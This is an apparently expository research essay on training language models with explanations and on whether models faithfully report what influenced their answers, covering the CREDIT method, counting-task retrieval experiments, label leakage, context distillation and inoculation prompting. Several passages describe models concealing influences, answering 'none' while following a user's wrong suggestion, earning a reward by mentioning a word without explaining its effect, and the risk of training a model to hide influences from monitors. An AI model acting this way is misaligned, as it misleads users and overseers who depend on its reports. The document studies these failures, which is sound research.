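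In the later experiment, Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned an insertion if it was influential and left it out if it wasn't. They used equal numbers of influential and non-influential cases, so always mentioning the insertion would earn no more reward than never mentioning it. The table gives the correlation between influence and mention on test questions from the datasets used in training.

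| Model | Insertion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 |

On datasets not used in training, the correlation for opinions was 0.69 for Qwen but 0.25 for Llama. For random words, it was below 0.1 in both models.

A model can also earn the reward by mentioning the inserted word without explaining its effect. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and "cuts to the chase". Llama first chose the option that Remy would give directions in an organized fashion, but when the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", it switched to the option that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation was that Remy would be concise, "without worrying about making sure they are accurate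 or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation received the full reward for including "tutorially", although it doesn't say that the word changed the answer and it argues against the option the model chose.

A similar gap appears between a model's reasoning and its final answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report the influence of outside information, such as a user's suggestion. One of its comparisons was verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2025 to train models to acknowledge cues in their reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026) also train models to do this, so that people monitoring the reasoning can see the cues.

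In this comparison, training added the sentence "The user suggested X, and that suggestion is shaping my answer here" to the reasoning whenever a suggestion was influential. The resulting Qwen3-8B model acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions in its reasoning but none in the statement it gave the user. The result was the same when the researchers left that statement out of the training loss, so the model had not simply learned to write "none" from the examples.

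In both studies, a model learned to report an influence in one place but failed to report it in another. We shouldn't assume that the same training will change how the model makes its decision, since that differs more from the trained report than another report does.

### Reports improve while decisions stay the same

Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a method, CREDIT, that trains the final report directly. Each question comes with outside information that points to a particular answer, and the model ends its response with a line naming what it relied on. The researchers then remove the information and ask the question four more times. If the model gave the suggested answer at first but gives it at most once in the four repeats, they count the information as influential. If the model gives that answer at least three times in the repeats, or didn't give it at first, they count the information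 as non-influential. They discard the remaining cases.

They then rewrite only the final line of the model's original response. If a suggestion influenced the answer, they name it and add that the model would not have given that answer without it. Otherwise they write "none". The model trains on these edited responses, which keep its original reasoning and answers even when a wrong suggestion had misled it.

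The researchers also measured the trained models' answers, so we can see what happened to their decisions. The table covers 500 trivia questions, each with a correct and an incorrect user suggestion. Report accuracy averages how often the model names influential suggestions and how often it leaves out non-influential ones, so a model that always says "none" scores 0.50. The middle column gives the share of suggestions that were influential, and the last column covers questions the model answers correctly on its own.

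| Model | Report accuracy | Influential suggestions | Right answers overturned by a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 21% → 21% | 19% → 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 → 0.88 | 15% → 15% | 12% → 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.57 → 0.88 | 54% → 54% | 51% → 40% |

For the two Qwen models, training changed the reports but barely changed the influence of suggestions. The DeepSeek model's rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 11 points, but on only about 85 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points if we treat the results before and after training as independent samples, so the fall could be chance. On a larger set of 1,708 questions, again with two suggestions each, the number of influential suggestions fell only slightly, from 1,413 to 1,371.

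A less successful experiment suggests that the type of training matters. Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for accurate reports, but they let the reward adjust the whole response, including the answer. The model's reports stayed close to chance, at 0.51, but the running average of its accuracy on the questions rose from 63% early in training to 79%. The reward did not depend on correctness. The researchers point out that the model could earn it by not following the suggestion and reporting "none", which would then be accurate. A target meant to improve the report can therefore change the decision instead. The experiment left out parts of Cheah and colleagues' method, so it isn't a fair test of it.

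Acknowledging suggestions in the reasoning may also have changed some answers, because the model writes its reasoning before its answer. On 105 questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy when given a correct suggestion rose from 87% to 94% after verbalization fine-tuning, while its accuracy when given a wrong one stayed at 59%.

We can't make the same check for Cheah and colleagues. They applied the training loss only to the explanation, after the decision was fixed, but the same weights produce both, so training could still have changed the decisions. They say they did not measure any such change or its effect on task performance. The rewards relied on influence measured in the original model, so some of the apparent gain in faithfulness may come from the trained model's decisions moving towards those measurements.

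The paper also describes its evaluation inconsistently. It compares explanations with the trained model's decisions in one passage and with the original model's decisions in another. If the second description is right, a high correlation shows that the trained model can describe what influenced the original model. Those explanations would be accurate for the trained model only if the two models still made the same decisions.

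### Is an accurate report enough?

One reply is that a report can be useful without changing the decision. Suppose a user suggests an answer and the model agrees. The user can't tell from the agreement whether the model would have given that answer anyway. If it would have, its answer gives the suggestion some independent support; otherwise, the model is only repeating what the user said.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user asks the trained Qwen3-8B which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. Without a suggestion from the user, the model answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it switched to that answer and reported that it had relied on nothing. With an accurate report, the user would have known not to treat the answer as confirmation of their suggestion.

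Large commercial models have the same problem. In tests from October 2026, nine of eleven models reported at most 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 10%. GPT-5 mini reported 71%, but it also cited the suggestion as an influence in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

CREDIT's reports give a user information that checking for agreement alone would not. When Qwen3-8B's answer matched the suggestion, report accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on the 500-question set, whereas a rule based on agreement scores 0.50 on such answers by construction. But after training, the model still sometimes mistook agreement for influence. In a wider test of 2,121 cases, it made 142 false claims of influence, 139 of them when its answer agreed with the information. In each of the 50 false claims that the researchers sampled, the model said it would not have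 given the answer without the information, but in nearly all of them it would have.

A model can therefore rely on a shortcut when it reports what influenced its answer. Training only on user suggestions made this worse, because the model learned to name suggestions and ignore other sources. Its report accuracy for web search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. On another set of questions, it wrote "none" in 63 of the 75 cases where a search result had changed its answer. Training on four types of information raised accuracy for search results to 0.84, but improved it little for notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model.

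Rerunning the model without the suggestion, where possible, is a better test of influence than asking the model. One extra run matched the researchers' measure of influence with about 0.97 accuracy, though this is slightly optimistic because the measure included that run. Rerunning takes more computation when there are several sources to check, and it is difficult when removing the information would change the task. A user who receives a single response may be unable to do it. The model's own reports are most useful in these cases, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people may take "none" as proof that the model used only its own knowledge. They also note that the same measurements could be used to train a model to hide an influence.

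Even a perfect report of what a model relies on doesn't change the model's decisions. In the invented example, a user could discard every prediction whose explanation mentions the topic. This would catch at least 500 of the 800 affected predictions before training on human explanations, and at most 50 afterwards. Perfect reports would catch all 800, but leave the user with only 200 predictions. That may be acceptable if a person can review the 800 discarded predictions. If the user needs a model that can classify both restaurant and film reviews, what the model relies on still has to change.

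## Can a model learn to use the feature that an explanation in its input names?

A model that receives an explanation before it predicts could use that explanation to pick out the relevant parts of the input, without any change to its weights. It would have to match what the explanation names to features it can find in the input. Hase and Bansal built an artificial counting task to test when a model can learn to do this.

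### The counting task

Each input is a sequence of 20 integers. The paper's example starts with an index, 962, and an indicator, 1. The other 18 integers include two 80s, one 40, seven 17s and two 27s. The explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which repeats the index and then lists two pairs of integers. The label depends on the first pair if the indicator is 1 and on the second pair if it is 2. The indicator here is 1, and there are more 80s than 40s, so the label is 1. If there were more 40s, it would be 0.

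The index stands for a text's topic, which helps a reader find a relevant explanation. The indicator stands for whatever in the text shows which part of that explanation applies. All sequences that start with 962 share the same explanation, which, unlike most e-SNLI explanations, doesn't reveal the label.

The training set has 5,000 sequences, ten for each of 500 indices, and each index's ten are split evenly between the two indicators. The test set has 50,000 new sequences with the same 500 indices. The pair that doesn't determine the label is a distractor, and it points to the correct label half the time. In the example, the distractor's 17s outnumber its 27s, so a model that counted the wrong pair would still get the label right.

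A model could solve the task without explanations by memorising four integers for each of the 500 indices. With the right explanation, it can read them instead.

### Finding the right explanation

Hase and Bansal used the retrieval model described earlier, which averages a classifier's predictions over retrieved explanations. The retriever and the classifier were both based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019. The weight of an explanation e for the input x is

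p(e|x) ∝ exp(f(e)·f(x)),

where f(e) and f(x) are the retriever's vectors for the two. In the main experiment, the classifier read six explanations at a time, and the average ran over the six highest-ranked groups. For the example above, the retriever should give most weight to explanations from other training sequences that start with 962.

| Model | Training sequences | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
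| No explanations | 5,000 | about 62% |
| No explanations | 50,000 | 87.11% |
| Explanations, retriever not trained on the task | 5,000 | about 91% |
| Explanations, retriever trained with the classifier | 5,000 | over 98% |

Explanations for 5,000 sequences helped the model more than 45,000 extra labelled sequences did. The trained retriever also did as well as one programmed to always find the matching index.

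This accuracy implies that the model relied on the right pair. The distractor points to the wrong label in half the test sequences, so a model that counted the distractor would get all of those sequences wrong. Even if all of this model's errors fell in that half, it would still get more than 96% of those sequences right.

The explanation lists both pairs in the same way and doesn't identify which one to prefer, so the model had to learn from the labels what the indicator means. The two pairs imply different labels in about 2,500 training sequences, and each of these is evidence about which pair matters. With explanations, the model can use all 2,500 to learn one rule, that 1 means the first pair and 2 means the second. Without them, it has about five such sequences for each index and must also work out which integers to count.

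### When the two pairs always agree

Hase and Bansal then made the two pairs agree in every training sequence and left the test data unchanged. They gave the model the correct explanation each time, so poor retrieval could not cause any failure. They also tried a shorter explanation that named only the pair that determined the label, (80, 40) in the example.

| Explanation | Pairs agree in half the training sequences | Pairs agree in all of them |
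|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | over 99% | about 75% |
| Only the right pair | about 75% | about 75% |

To see where 75% comes from, we can work out how several simple rules would score on the test set.

| Rule | When the pairs agree | When they disagree | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the right pair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always count the first pair | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Answer 1 if either pair points to 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
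| Count the wrong pair | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Always counting the first pair gives the right answer on half of the disagreements because the indicator is 1 half the time. Answering 1 if either pair points to 1 means answering 1 on every disagreement, which is right for the half labeled 1. Hase and Bansal think their models probably used the second rule, but both rules give the same score. A model that counts the right pair in a share q of the disagreements scores 1/2 + q/2, so a score of 75% means q = 1/2, which is no better than choosing a pair at random.

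When the pairs always agree, a model can ignore the explanation without increasing its training loss, as the earlier algebra showed. The model still did better with the explanation than without it. The explanation seems to have helped the model find the two relevant pairs among the other integers, but not choose between them. The equivalent for film and restaurant reviews would be a model that learns to ignore length and punctuation but still can't tell whether the person meant sentiment or topic.

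The longer explanations failed only when the correlation between the pairs was perfect, so a few exceptions are enough for them to work. If the correlation is ρ, the pairs disagree in a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the sequences. At a correlation of 0.9, they would disagree in 250 of 5,000 sequences, and a model that counted the wrong pair would get all 250 wrong.

The failure of the shorter explanation is harder to account for. When the pairs agreed only half the time, using it would have helped the model predict the labels, and a person would find "count the 80s and 40s" easier than a list of four integers and a rule for choosing between them. Hase and Bansal point out that adding one 80 and one 40 to the end of the sequence never changes which of them is more common, so the two extra numbers look like part of the sequence. But the longer explanation also adds one copy of each integer it names,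 so this can't be the whole reason.

More training data might have solved the problem. In another test, the researchers added 5 to every integer in the longer explanations, so that 80 became 85. The model did poorly with a small training set but learned the correct interpretation from a larger one. The researchers did not report the same test for the shorter explanations.

### Six conditions, and three real datasets

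Hase and Bansal drew up six conditions from these experiments. The first must hold for explanations to help at all, and the other five must hold for a model to learn to retrieve them.

| Condition | Evidence from the counting task |
|---|---|
| The explanation makes useful information easier to infer than it is from the input alone | With two indices instead of 500, the model did just as well without explanations |
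| An easily computed feature links inputs to relevant explanations | Removing the index from the input cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7% |
| The explanation of one example is relevant to others | When every training sequence had a different explanation, retrieval added 7.6 points if similar indices had similar integers, and 4.3 if they didn't |
| The classifier knows, or can learn, how to interpret explanations | Accuracy stayed at about 75% when the two pairs always agreed |
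| The classifier is good enough before the retriever starts training | Training both from the start failed |
| The retriever is good enough before the classifier starts training | Starting from an ordinary RoBERTa retriever worked about as badly as starting from random weights |

The model exceeded 90% accuracy even when explanations were incomplete or inexact, by combining several of them. In one version, each explanation was split between two sequences, so that one came with (80, 0, 17, 0) and the other with (0, 40, 0, 27). In another, the researchers shifted each integer at random by up to 2.

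The same method did not help on real data from e-SNLI, TACRED and SemEval, another dataset for identifying relations in sentences. The last column gives the difference with its 95% confidence interval.

| Dataset | Training examples | Without explanations | With retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83% | 85.04% | +0.21 ± 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52% | 86.03% | +0.51 ± 0.98 |
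| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90% | 87.55% | −0.35 ± 0.92 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21% | 75.73% | +0.52 ± 2.29 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94% | 76.91% | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24% | 84.51% | +0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51% | 86.14% | +0.63 ± 0.78 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29% | 88.59% | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

Every interval includes zero. By comparison, doubling the labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without any explanations, raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.3 points or so.

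Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of the six conditions must fail on these datasets, but they can't say which. The condition most likely to have failed may differ between datasets. TACRED has only 169 explanations for 42 relations, and each describes a specific phrase, so few of them will be relevant to a new sentence. e-SNLI has more than half a million explanations, but RoBERTa had probably already learned the kind of fact they state, such as that not all babies are blonde.

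None of the three test sets was designed to show which features a model relies on, so the explanations could have changed what a model relied on without changing the scores.

### What pretraining might supply

In the counting task, the classifier had to learn from 5,000 sequences what a list of five integers meant. A person who explains a label in English can usually assume that the listener already understands English. Hase and Bansal expected large language models to learn how to interpret explanations during pretraining, citing GPT-3's ability to follow descriptions of new tasks in its prompt. If so, an explanation could separate confounded features even when the labels in the prompt can't.

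*Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, the study of a 280-billion-parameter model that Hase and Bansal cited in 2022, offers some early evidence for their view. Lampinen and colleagues wrote both this paper and the separate one about agents and odd objects. But a model may answer better after reading explanations for many reasons, so we need examples in which two features are confounded to find out whether it uses the feature named in the explanations.

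Si and colleagues used such examples in their GPT-3 experiments. Besides measuring which feature the models preferred, they tried several ways of pointing to one of the two features in the 16 ambiguous examples:

- An instruction at the start described the task, for example to answer "1" for film reviews and "0" for restaurant reviews.
- An explanation after each example gave the value of the feature, such as "The review is from IMDB movie reviews. Therefore, the answer is 1." The model wrote a similar sentence for the new review before answering.
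- Meaningful words such as "short" and "long" replaced the labels 1 and 0.
- Eight of the 16 examples were replaced with ones in which the features disagreed and the label followed the intended one.

They then tested the models on 1,200 examples in which the two features disagreed. The table shows how often the models followed the feature the prompt pointed to when it wasn't the usual one for the task, such as the length of a review instead of its sentiment. The figures are averages over many features and datasets.

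| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Eight examples that separate the features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Explanations more than doubled the instruction-tuned model's use of the named feature, even though both features still predicted the labels perfectly. They worked better than the eight examples that separated the features, although such examples would normally be the most direct evidence. Explanations gave the counting-task model no such help when the features were perfectly confounded, so pretraining seems to make a difference.

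The original GPT-3 benefited from explanations but not from instructions, possibly because it could use the explanations without understanding them as reasons. It only had to continue a pattern by writing where the review came from and then the digit that had followed that phrase before. An instruction has no such pattern to copy. The instruction-tuned model could use both, which suggests that pretraining on text did not supply the whole interpretation function. But the two versions also had different pretraining data, so the tuning may not have made the difference.

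### Competing with what the model already prefers

The averages hide very large differences between features. These are some of the results for the instruction-tuned model:

| Texts | Named feature | No change | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Reviews | Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Reviews | Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 15.6% | 49.5% |
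| Online comments | Length | 54.1% | 80.4% | 96.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Genre | 34.1% | 75.8% | 83.9% |
| Sentence pairs | Word overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% | 42.3% |

The first row is the example of film and restaurant reviews. With no instruction, the model behaved much like model A, which relies on sentiment. A sentence or two of instruction in the prompt made it behave like model B, which relies on topic. But the instruction defined the whole task, including which digit to use for which answer, so the model could have followed it without learning anything from the 16 examples.

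The results for length show how much the competing feature matters. The explanations used almost the same words for reviews and comments, namely that the text was shorter or longer than 40 words. The model followed length in 96.4% of comments but only 57.4% of reviews. It could evidently judge the length of a comment, so its difficulty with reviews probably came from its preference for sentiment, which it had followed 98.6% of the time before the researchers intervened. In the comments, length competed with toxicity, for which the model had no strong preference.

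Si and colleagues likewise conclude that a strong preference is hard to override. They also say that models are difficult to steer towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap, in all conditions. Their result for comment length contradicts this, but word overlap was difficult. Explanations that named word overlap reduced the original GPT-3's use of it from 69.5% to 50.0%.

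A result near 50% does not by itself show that the model uses the named feature. Half of the test examples have the label 1 according to that feature, so a model that always answers 1 also follows it 50% of the time. When explanations about punctuation moved the model from 0.9% to 49.5%, it clearly relied less on sentiment, but it may not have started to use punctuation.

### Explanations and shortcuts in a prompt

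Si and colleagues wrote one template for each value of a feature and repeated it word for word. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used explanations closer to those that annotators write. He, Wu and colleagues put eight explained examples, mostly from e-SNLI, into the prompts of five language models. They tested the models on two ordinary datasets and eight designed to be difficult, including HANS, whose paired sentences overlap in wording.

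The researchers compared human explanations with ones written by ChatGPT. They showed ChatGPT one human explanation for each label, then gave it more labeled examples to explain.

| Model | Average, no explanations | Average, human | Average, ChatGPT | HANS, no explanations | HANS, human | HANS, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
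| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4% | 59.8% | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 66.2% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 76.0% |

Human explanations made all five models more accurate on the ordinary SNLI test set but made four of them less accurate on HANS. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 6.1 points on SNLI and lost 1.4 on HANS. With ChatGPT's explanations, all five improved on HANS. So explanations in a prompt can reduce errors that come from a shortcut, but we can't predict whether they will from accuracy on an ordinary test set or from whether a person wrote them.

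It is less clear that the models improved because the explanations named better features. In one test pair, the premise is that not all people have had your opportunities, and the hypothesis is that some people have not had them. With human explanations in its input, Zephyr restated the pair as an "if ... then" sentence, while with ChatGPT's it wrote that the hypothesis was a direct result of the premise and that the label was entailment. He and colleagues consider the second kind of explanation more meaningful, but it doesn't name any feature of the input. It may help simply because the model writes out how the two sentences are related before it answers.

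The researchers also shuffled the explanations within the prompt, so that each example had the wrong one. GPT-3.5-turbo then did worse than with no explanations, which shows that the content mattered. But a shuffled e-SNLI explanation will often contradict the label next to it, which could make a model do worse even if it had learned nothing about features from the correct explanations. Ludan and colleagues avoided this problem in their fine-tuning experiments by swapping explanations only between examples with the same label.

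The style of the explanations also had a surprisingly large effect. ChatGPT wrote long explanations when it saw no human ones, and Mistral's average accuracy fell to 46.4%. Asking ChatGPT for shorter explanations, of about 27 tokens, raised it to 56.2%.

### Is the model responding to the meaning?

These models are several years old, and newer ones generally follow instructions much better. But a prompt can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) compares direct instructions, such as "Always pick an even number", with irrelevant prompts that push a model towards the same output. The irrelevant prompts usually had the stronger effect. This was clearest in the Qwen models and seemed to increase with their capability. The results show that a change in a model's answers after an instruction is weak evidence that the model used what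 the instruction said. However, the experiments concern a preference for certain outputs, so they don't show which of two confounded features a model would use.

A better test is to change which feature the explanation names and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Si and colleagues came close to this by giving the same models explanations that named one feature or the other. One set of examples used online comments in which toxicity was confounded with the religious group mentioned. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 followed the religious group in 42.3% of the test comments when the explanations named toxicity, and in 94.3% when they named the group. If the explanations mattered only as extra text in the prompt, changing the feature they named would not reverse their effect.

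People often don't know which feature to name. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a 2025 paper on models that answer questions about images, includes a prompt for this situation that has the model describe any features that might be spurious and then answer without using them. The model therefore has to supply the explanation as well as follow it. This can only work if the model recognises the feature it would otherwise have used, and the experiments on user suggestions showed that models often fail to report what influenced them.

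## Does the effect of an explanation in the input last once it is removed?

An explanation in a prompt can change a prediction without changing the model. When Si and colleagues told the instruction-tuned GPT-3 to sort reviews by topic, it almost always did. But its weights stayed the same, so it would go back to sorting by sentiment once they deleted the instruction. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) notes more generally that improvements from text in a prompt disappear when the text is removed.

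The effect of an explanation lasts only if training stores it in the weights. To test this, we can train one model on inputs with explanations attached and another on the same inputs without them, then give both models new inputs without explanations. If the first model relies more on the features that the explanations named, the effect has lasted. But the first model may instead have learned to find the answer in the explanation, which doesn't help when there is no explanation.

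### When the explanation reveals the label

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a baby who decides that a guitar seems fun to play with, and the hypothesis is "A blonde baby." The premise doesn't mention hair, so the label is neutral, and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." A model could learn that explanations starting with "not all" go with neutral labels and then answer without reading either sentence, which researchers call label leakage.

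Changing the premise but not the explanation would show whether a model reads only the explanation. If we change "the baby" to "the blonde baby" in the premise, the hypothesis now follows from it, but a model that reads only the explanation will still answer "neutral".

An explanation's wording can reveal its label even when the explanation is wrong. *NILE* (2020) describes a system that writes one explanation for each possible label. In one example, the premise describes two women embracing, and the hypothesis is about sisters hugging goodbye. The system's explanation for "entailment" is "Sisters are women", and its explanation for "contradiction" is that the women "cannot be embracing if they are hugging goodbye". For "neutral", the correct label, it writes that two women embracing "does not imply" that they are sisters. We can match each explanation to its label without knowing which label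 is correct.

Camburu and colleagues filtered out e-SNLI explanations close to uninformative templates. They also preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". The first explanation is more informative, but it still reveals that the label is neutral.

To measure how much human explanations reveal about the labels, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained versions of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, to predict labels from the input, the explanation or both. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with explanations. Each question has three answer choices in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. The explanation-only models for CoS-E were given the answer choices but not the question. The input-only figures below are the scores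 with both input and explanation minus the reported gain from adding explanations.

| Dataset | Input only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 69.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 61.8% | 68.6% | 80.8% |

On all three datasets, the explanation alone was more useful than the input alone. Adding the premise and hypothesis to the explanation improved the e-SNLI model's accuracy by only one point.

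Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E. They count an explanation as leaking if a T5 model can predict the answer from it alone. Three of the researchers also judged a sample of 600 human and model-written explanations. They agreed with T5 on 468, and in most of the other cases they could infer the answer from the explanation when T5 couldn't.

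Hase and colleagues point out that leaking the label doesn't make an explanation bad, since a good reason often makes the answer clear. They also had crowdworkers rate explanations and found that the best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the label. Keeping only the highest-rated explanations could therefore make leakage worse.

When an explanation reveals the label, it weakens the training signal for learning from the rest of the input. With the usual classification loss, training raises the score of the correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. If three labels start out equally likely, this factor is 0.67. If the explanation alone has raised p to 0.98, the factor is 0.02, so the features of the premise and hypothesis get about 3% of the training signal they would have had at the start.

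Wiegreffe and colleagues have some evidence that models come to depend on explanations in the input. They trained models on inputs with human explanations, then replaced those explanations with ones that another model had generated from the input. Accuracy on CoS-E 1.0 fell from 90.4% to 57.1%, compared with 69.2% for a model trained and tested without explanations. On e-SNLI it fell from 98.7% to 89.3%, compared with 91.0% without explanations. The models had evidently come to rely too heavily on the explanations. But the generated explanations may have misled them, and accuracy might have fallen less if the explanations had simply been removed.

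One remedy is to leave out the explanation for some training examples. Hase and colleagues did this at random when training the T5 model they used to measure leakage, and left out the input for other examples, so that the model would learn to use both the input and the explanation. This trains a model to answer without an explanation. But if sentiment and topic are confounded, the examples without explanations still don't train it to rely on sentiment rather than topic.

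### Keeping the explanations in the model

*ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) uses the same explanations for every input, so they can't leak the label of a particular example. One of its test tasks is to decide whether two people mentioned in a sentence are married. A developer writes a set of statements, such as that the two people went on a honeymoon. A version of BERT trained on natural language inference compares the sentence with each statement and produces 768 numbers per comparison, which a classifier uses to make the decision.

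With 40 statements, the F1 score for finding married couples rose from 52.9 to 63.5. F1 combines the share of real couples that the model finds with the share of its claimed couples that are real. Replacing words in the statements with random ones still gave an F1 of 56.4, so about a third of the gain did not depend on what the statements meant. In a second task, deciding whether a chemical causes a disease, the original statements raised F1 from 49.7 to 52.4 and the randomized ones did not help.

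Murty and colleagues needed only about 2,000 labelled examples with the 40 statements to match the result from 22,000 without them. They wrote each statement in a minute or less.

ExpBERT still needs its explanations at test time. They are effectively part of the model, so any change in what the model relies on lasts as long as they stay in place. Removing them would take away most of the input features the classifier was trained on.

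To see when the statements could shift reliance towards sentiment, suppose the classifier already has one feature for sentiment and one for topic, and that the two are perfectly confounded. Each of n statements about praise adds another copy of the sentiment feature. Weight decay gives every copy the same weight, so the share of the total weight on sentiment is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

This rises from 0.50 with no statements to 0.90 with eight. The increase requires BERT's numbers to track the praise itself, not something that accompanies it, such as actors' names. Statements about topic would shift the weight towards topic in the same way. The gains on married couples and diseases don't show whether such a shift happened, because F1 on ordinary test data doesn't separate confounded features.

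A model that writes its own explanations doesn't need a person at test time either. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a system that generates an explanation from the input alone has to predict the label implicitly. To write "Not all babies are blonde", for example, the model must already have worked out that the pair is neutral. A spurious feature can therefore still affect the answer, either through the explanation or directly, like the username in the earlier example. A lasting change requires training to block both routes.

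### Training a model to act as if it had read the text

Context distillation tries to move the effect of a text into the weights. The same language model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher reads the text. If c is the text and x₁, ..., xₙ are inputs, the teacher produces an answer yᵢ to each xᵢ after reading c. Training then minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ),

the loss of a student that sees only xᵢ. The student has to change its weights wherever the text changed the teacher's answers.

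*Learning by Distilling Context* reports that a student model can learn instructions and explanations from a teacher that reads them, and that later instructions can overwrite earlier ones. The teacher may write out intermediate steps, but the student learns to give the final answer directly. When the teacher read training examples for turning questions into database queries, distillation beat ordinary training on those examples by 9%.

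Distillation can only pass on what the teacher does. GPT-3 rarely sorted reviews by length even when Si and colleagues instructed it to, so a student that copied it perfectly would rarely do so either. What the student learns also depends on the inputs. If the teacher is told to use sentiment but is given only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, a student that uses topic can give all the same answers. A positive restaurant review would distinguish that student from the teacher, and it wouldn't need a human label because the teacher supplies one.

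If the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers, even confounded reviews might help. A teacher that relies on sentiment should be less confident about a lukewarm film review than about an enthusiastic one. A student that relies only on topic would give both reviews the same probability, so it would not match the teacher.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes distillation over many queries as more robust than distillation from a single query. For our purpose, the explanation should also be general enough to apply to many inputs. If the teacher is given "Not all babies are blonde" with the pair it explains, the teacher will answer "neutral", and the student will learn only that this pair is neutral, which it could have learned from the label. An explanation such as "judge the review by its praise" is more useful, because the teacher can apply it to reviews that nobody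 has explained.

In Hase and Bansal's framework, the teacher acts as the interpretation function. It turns the explanation into answers on new inputs, much like a hand-written rule in data augmentation. The explanation is an input for the teacher but works more like a prior for the student.

### Text that is present only during training

Unlike distillation, inoculation prompting shows the text to the model being trained, and the developer removes it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea separately, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*.

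Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and kept them on other kinds of questions. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

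They suggest that because the model can already predict the Spanish from the instruction, training changes its general behavior less. A leaked label has a similar effect, except that here the developer wants the model to learn less.

As with other explanations in the input, the text only works if the model can interpret it. In one experiment, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations could then inoculate the model, but the same prompts didn't work before it had learned the associations.

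Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for the effect. Let a be how strongly the original model shows a trait without the instruction, b how strongly it shows the trait with the instruction, and t the level in the training data. After training and without the instruction, they predict a level of

a + k(t − b),

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose a = 10, t = 80 and k = 1. Without inoculation, b equals a and the trait rises to 80. An instruction that already brings it to 70 leaves a final level of only 20. In 32 comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower for large effects.

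An instruction can also suppress a trait the developer wants. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training prevented the model from becoming brief, but it became almost as playful as it would have without the instruction. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction already produced much of the empathy.

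### A spurious cue in restaurant reviews

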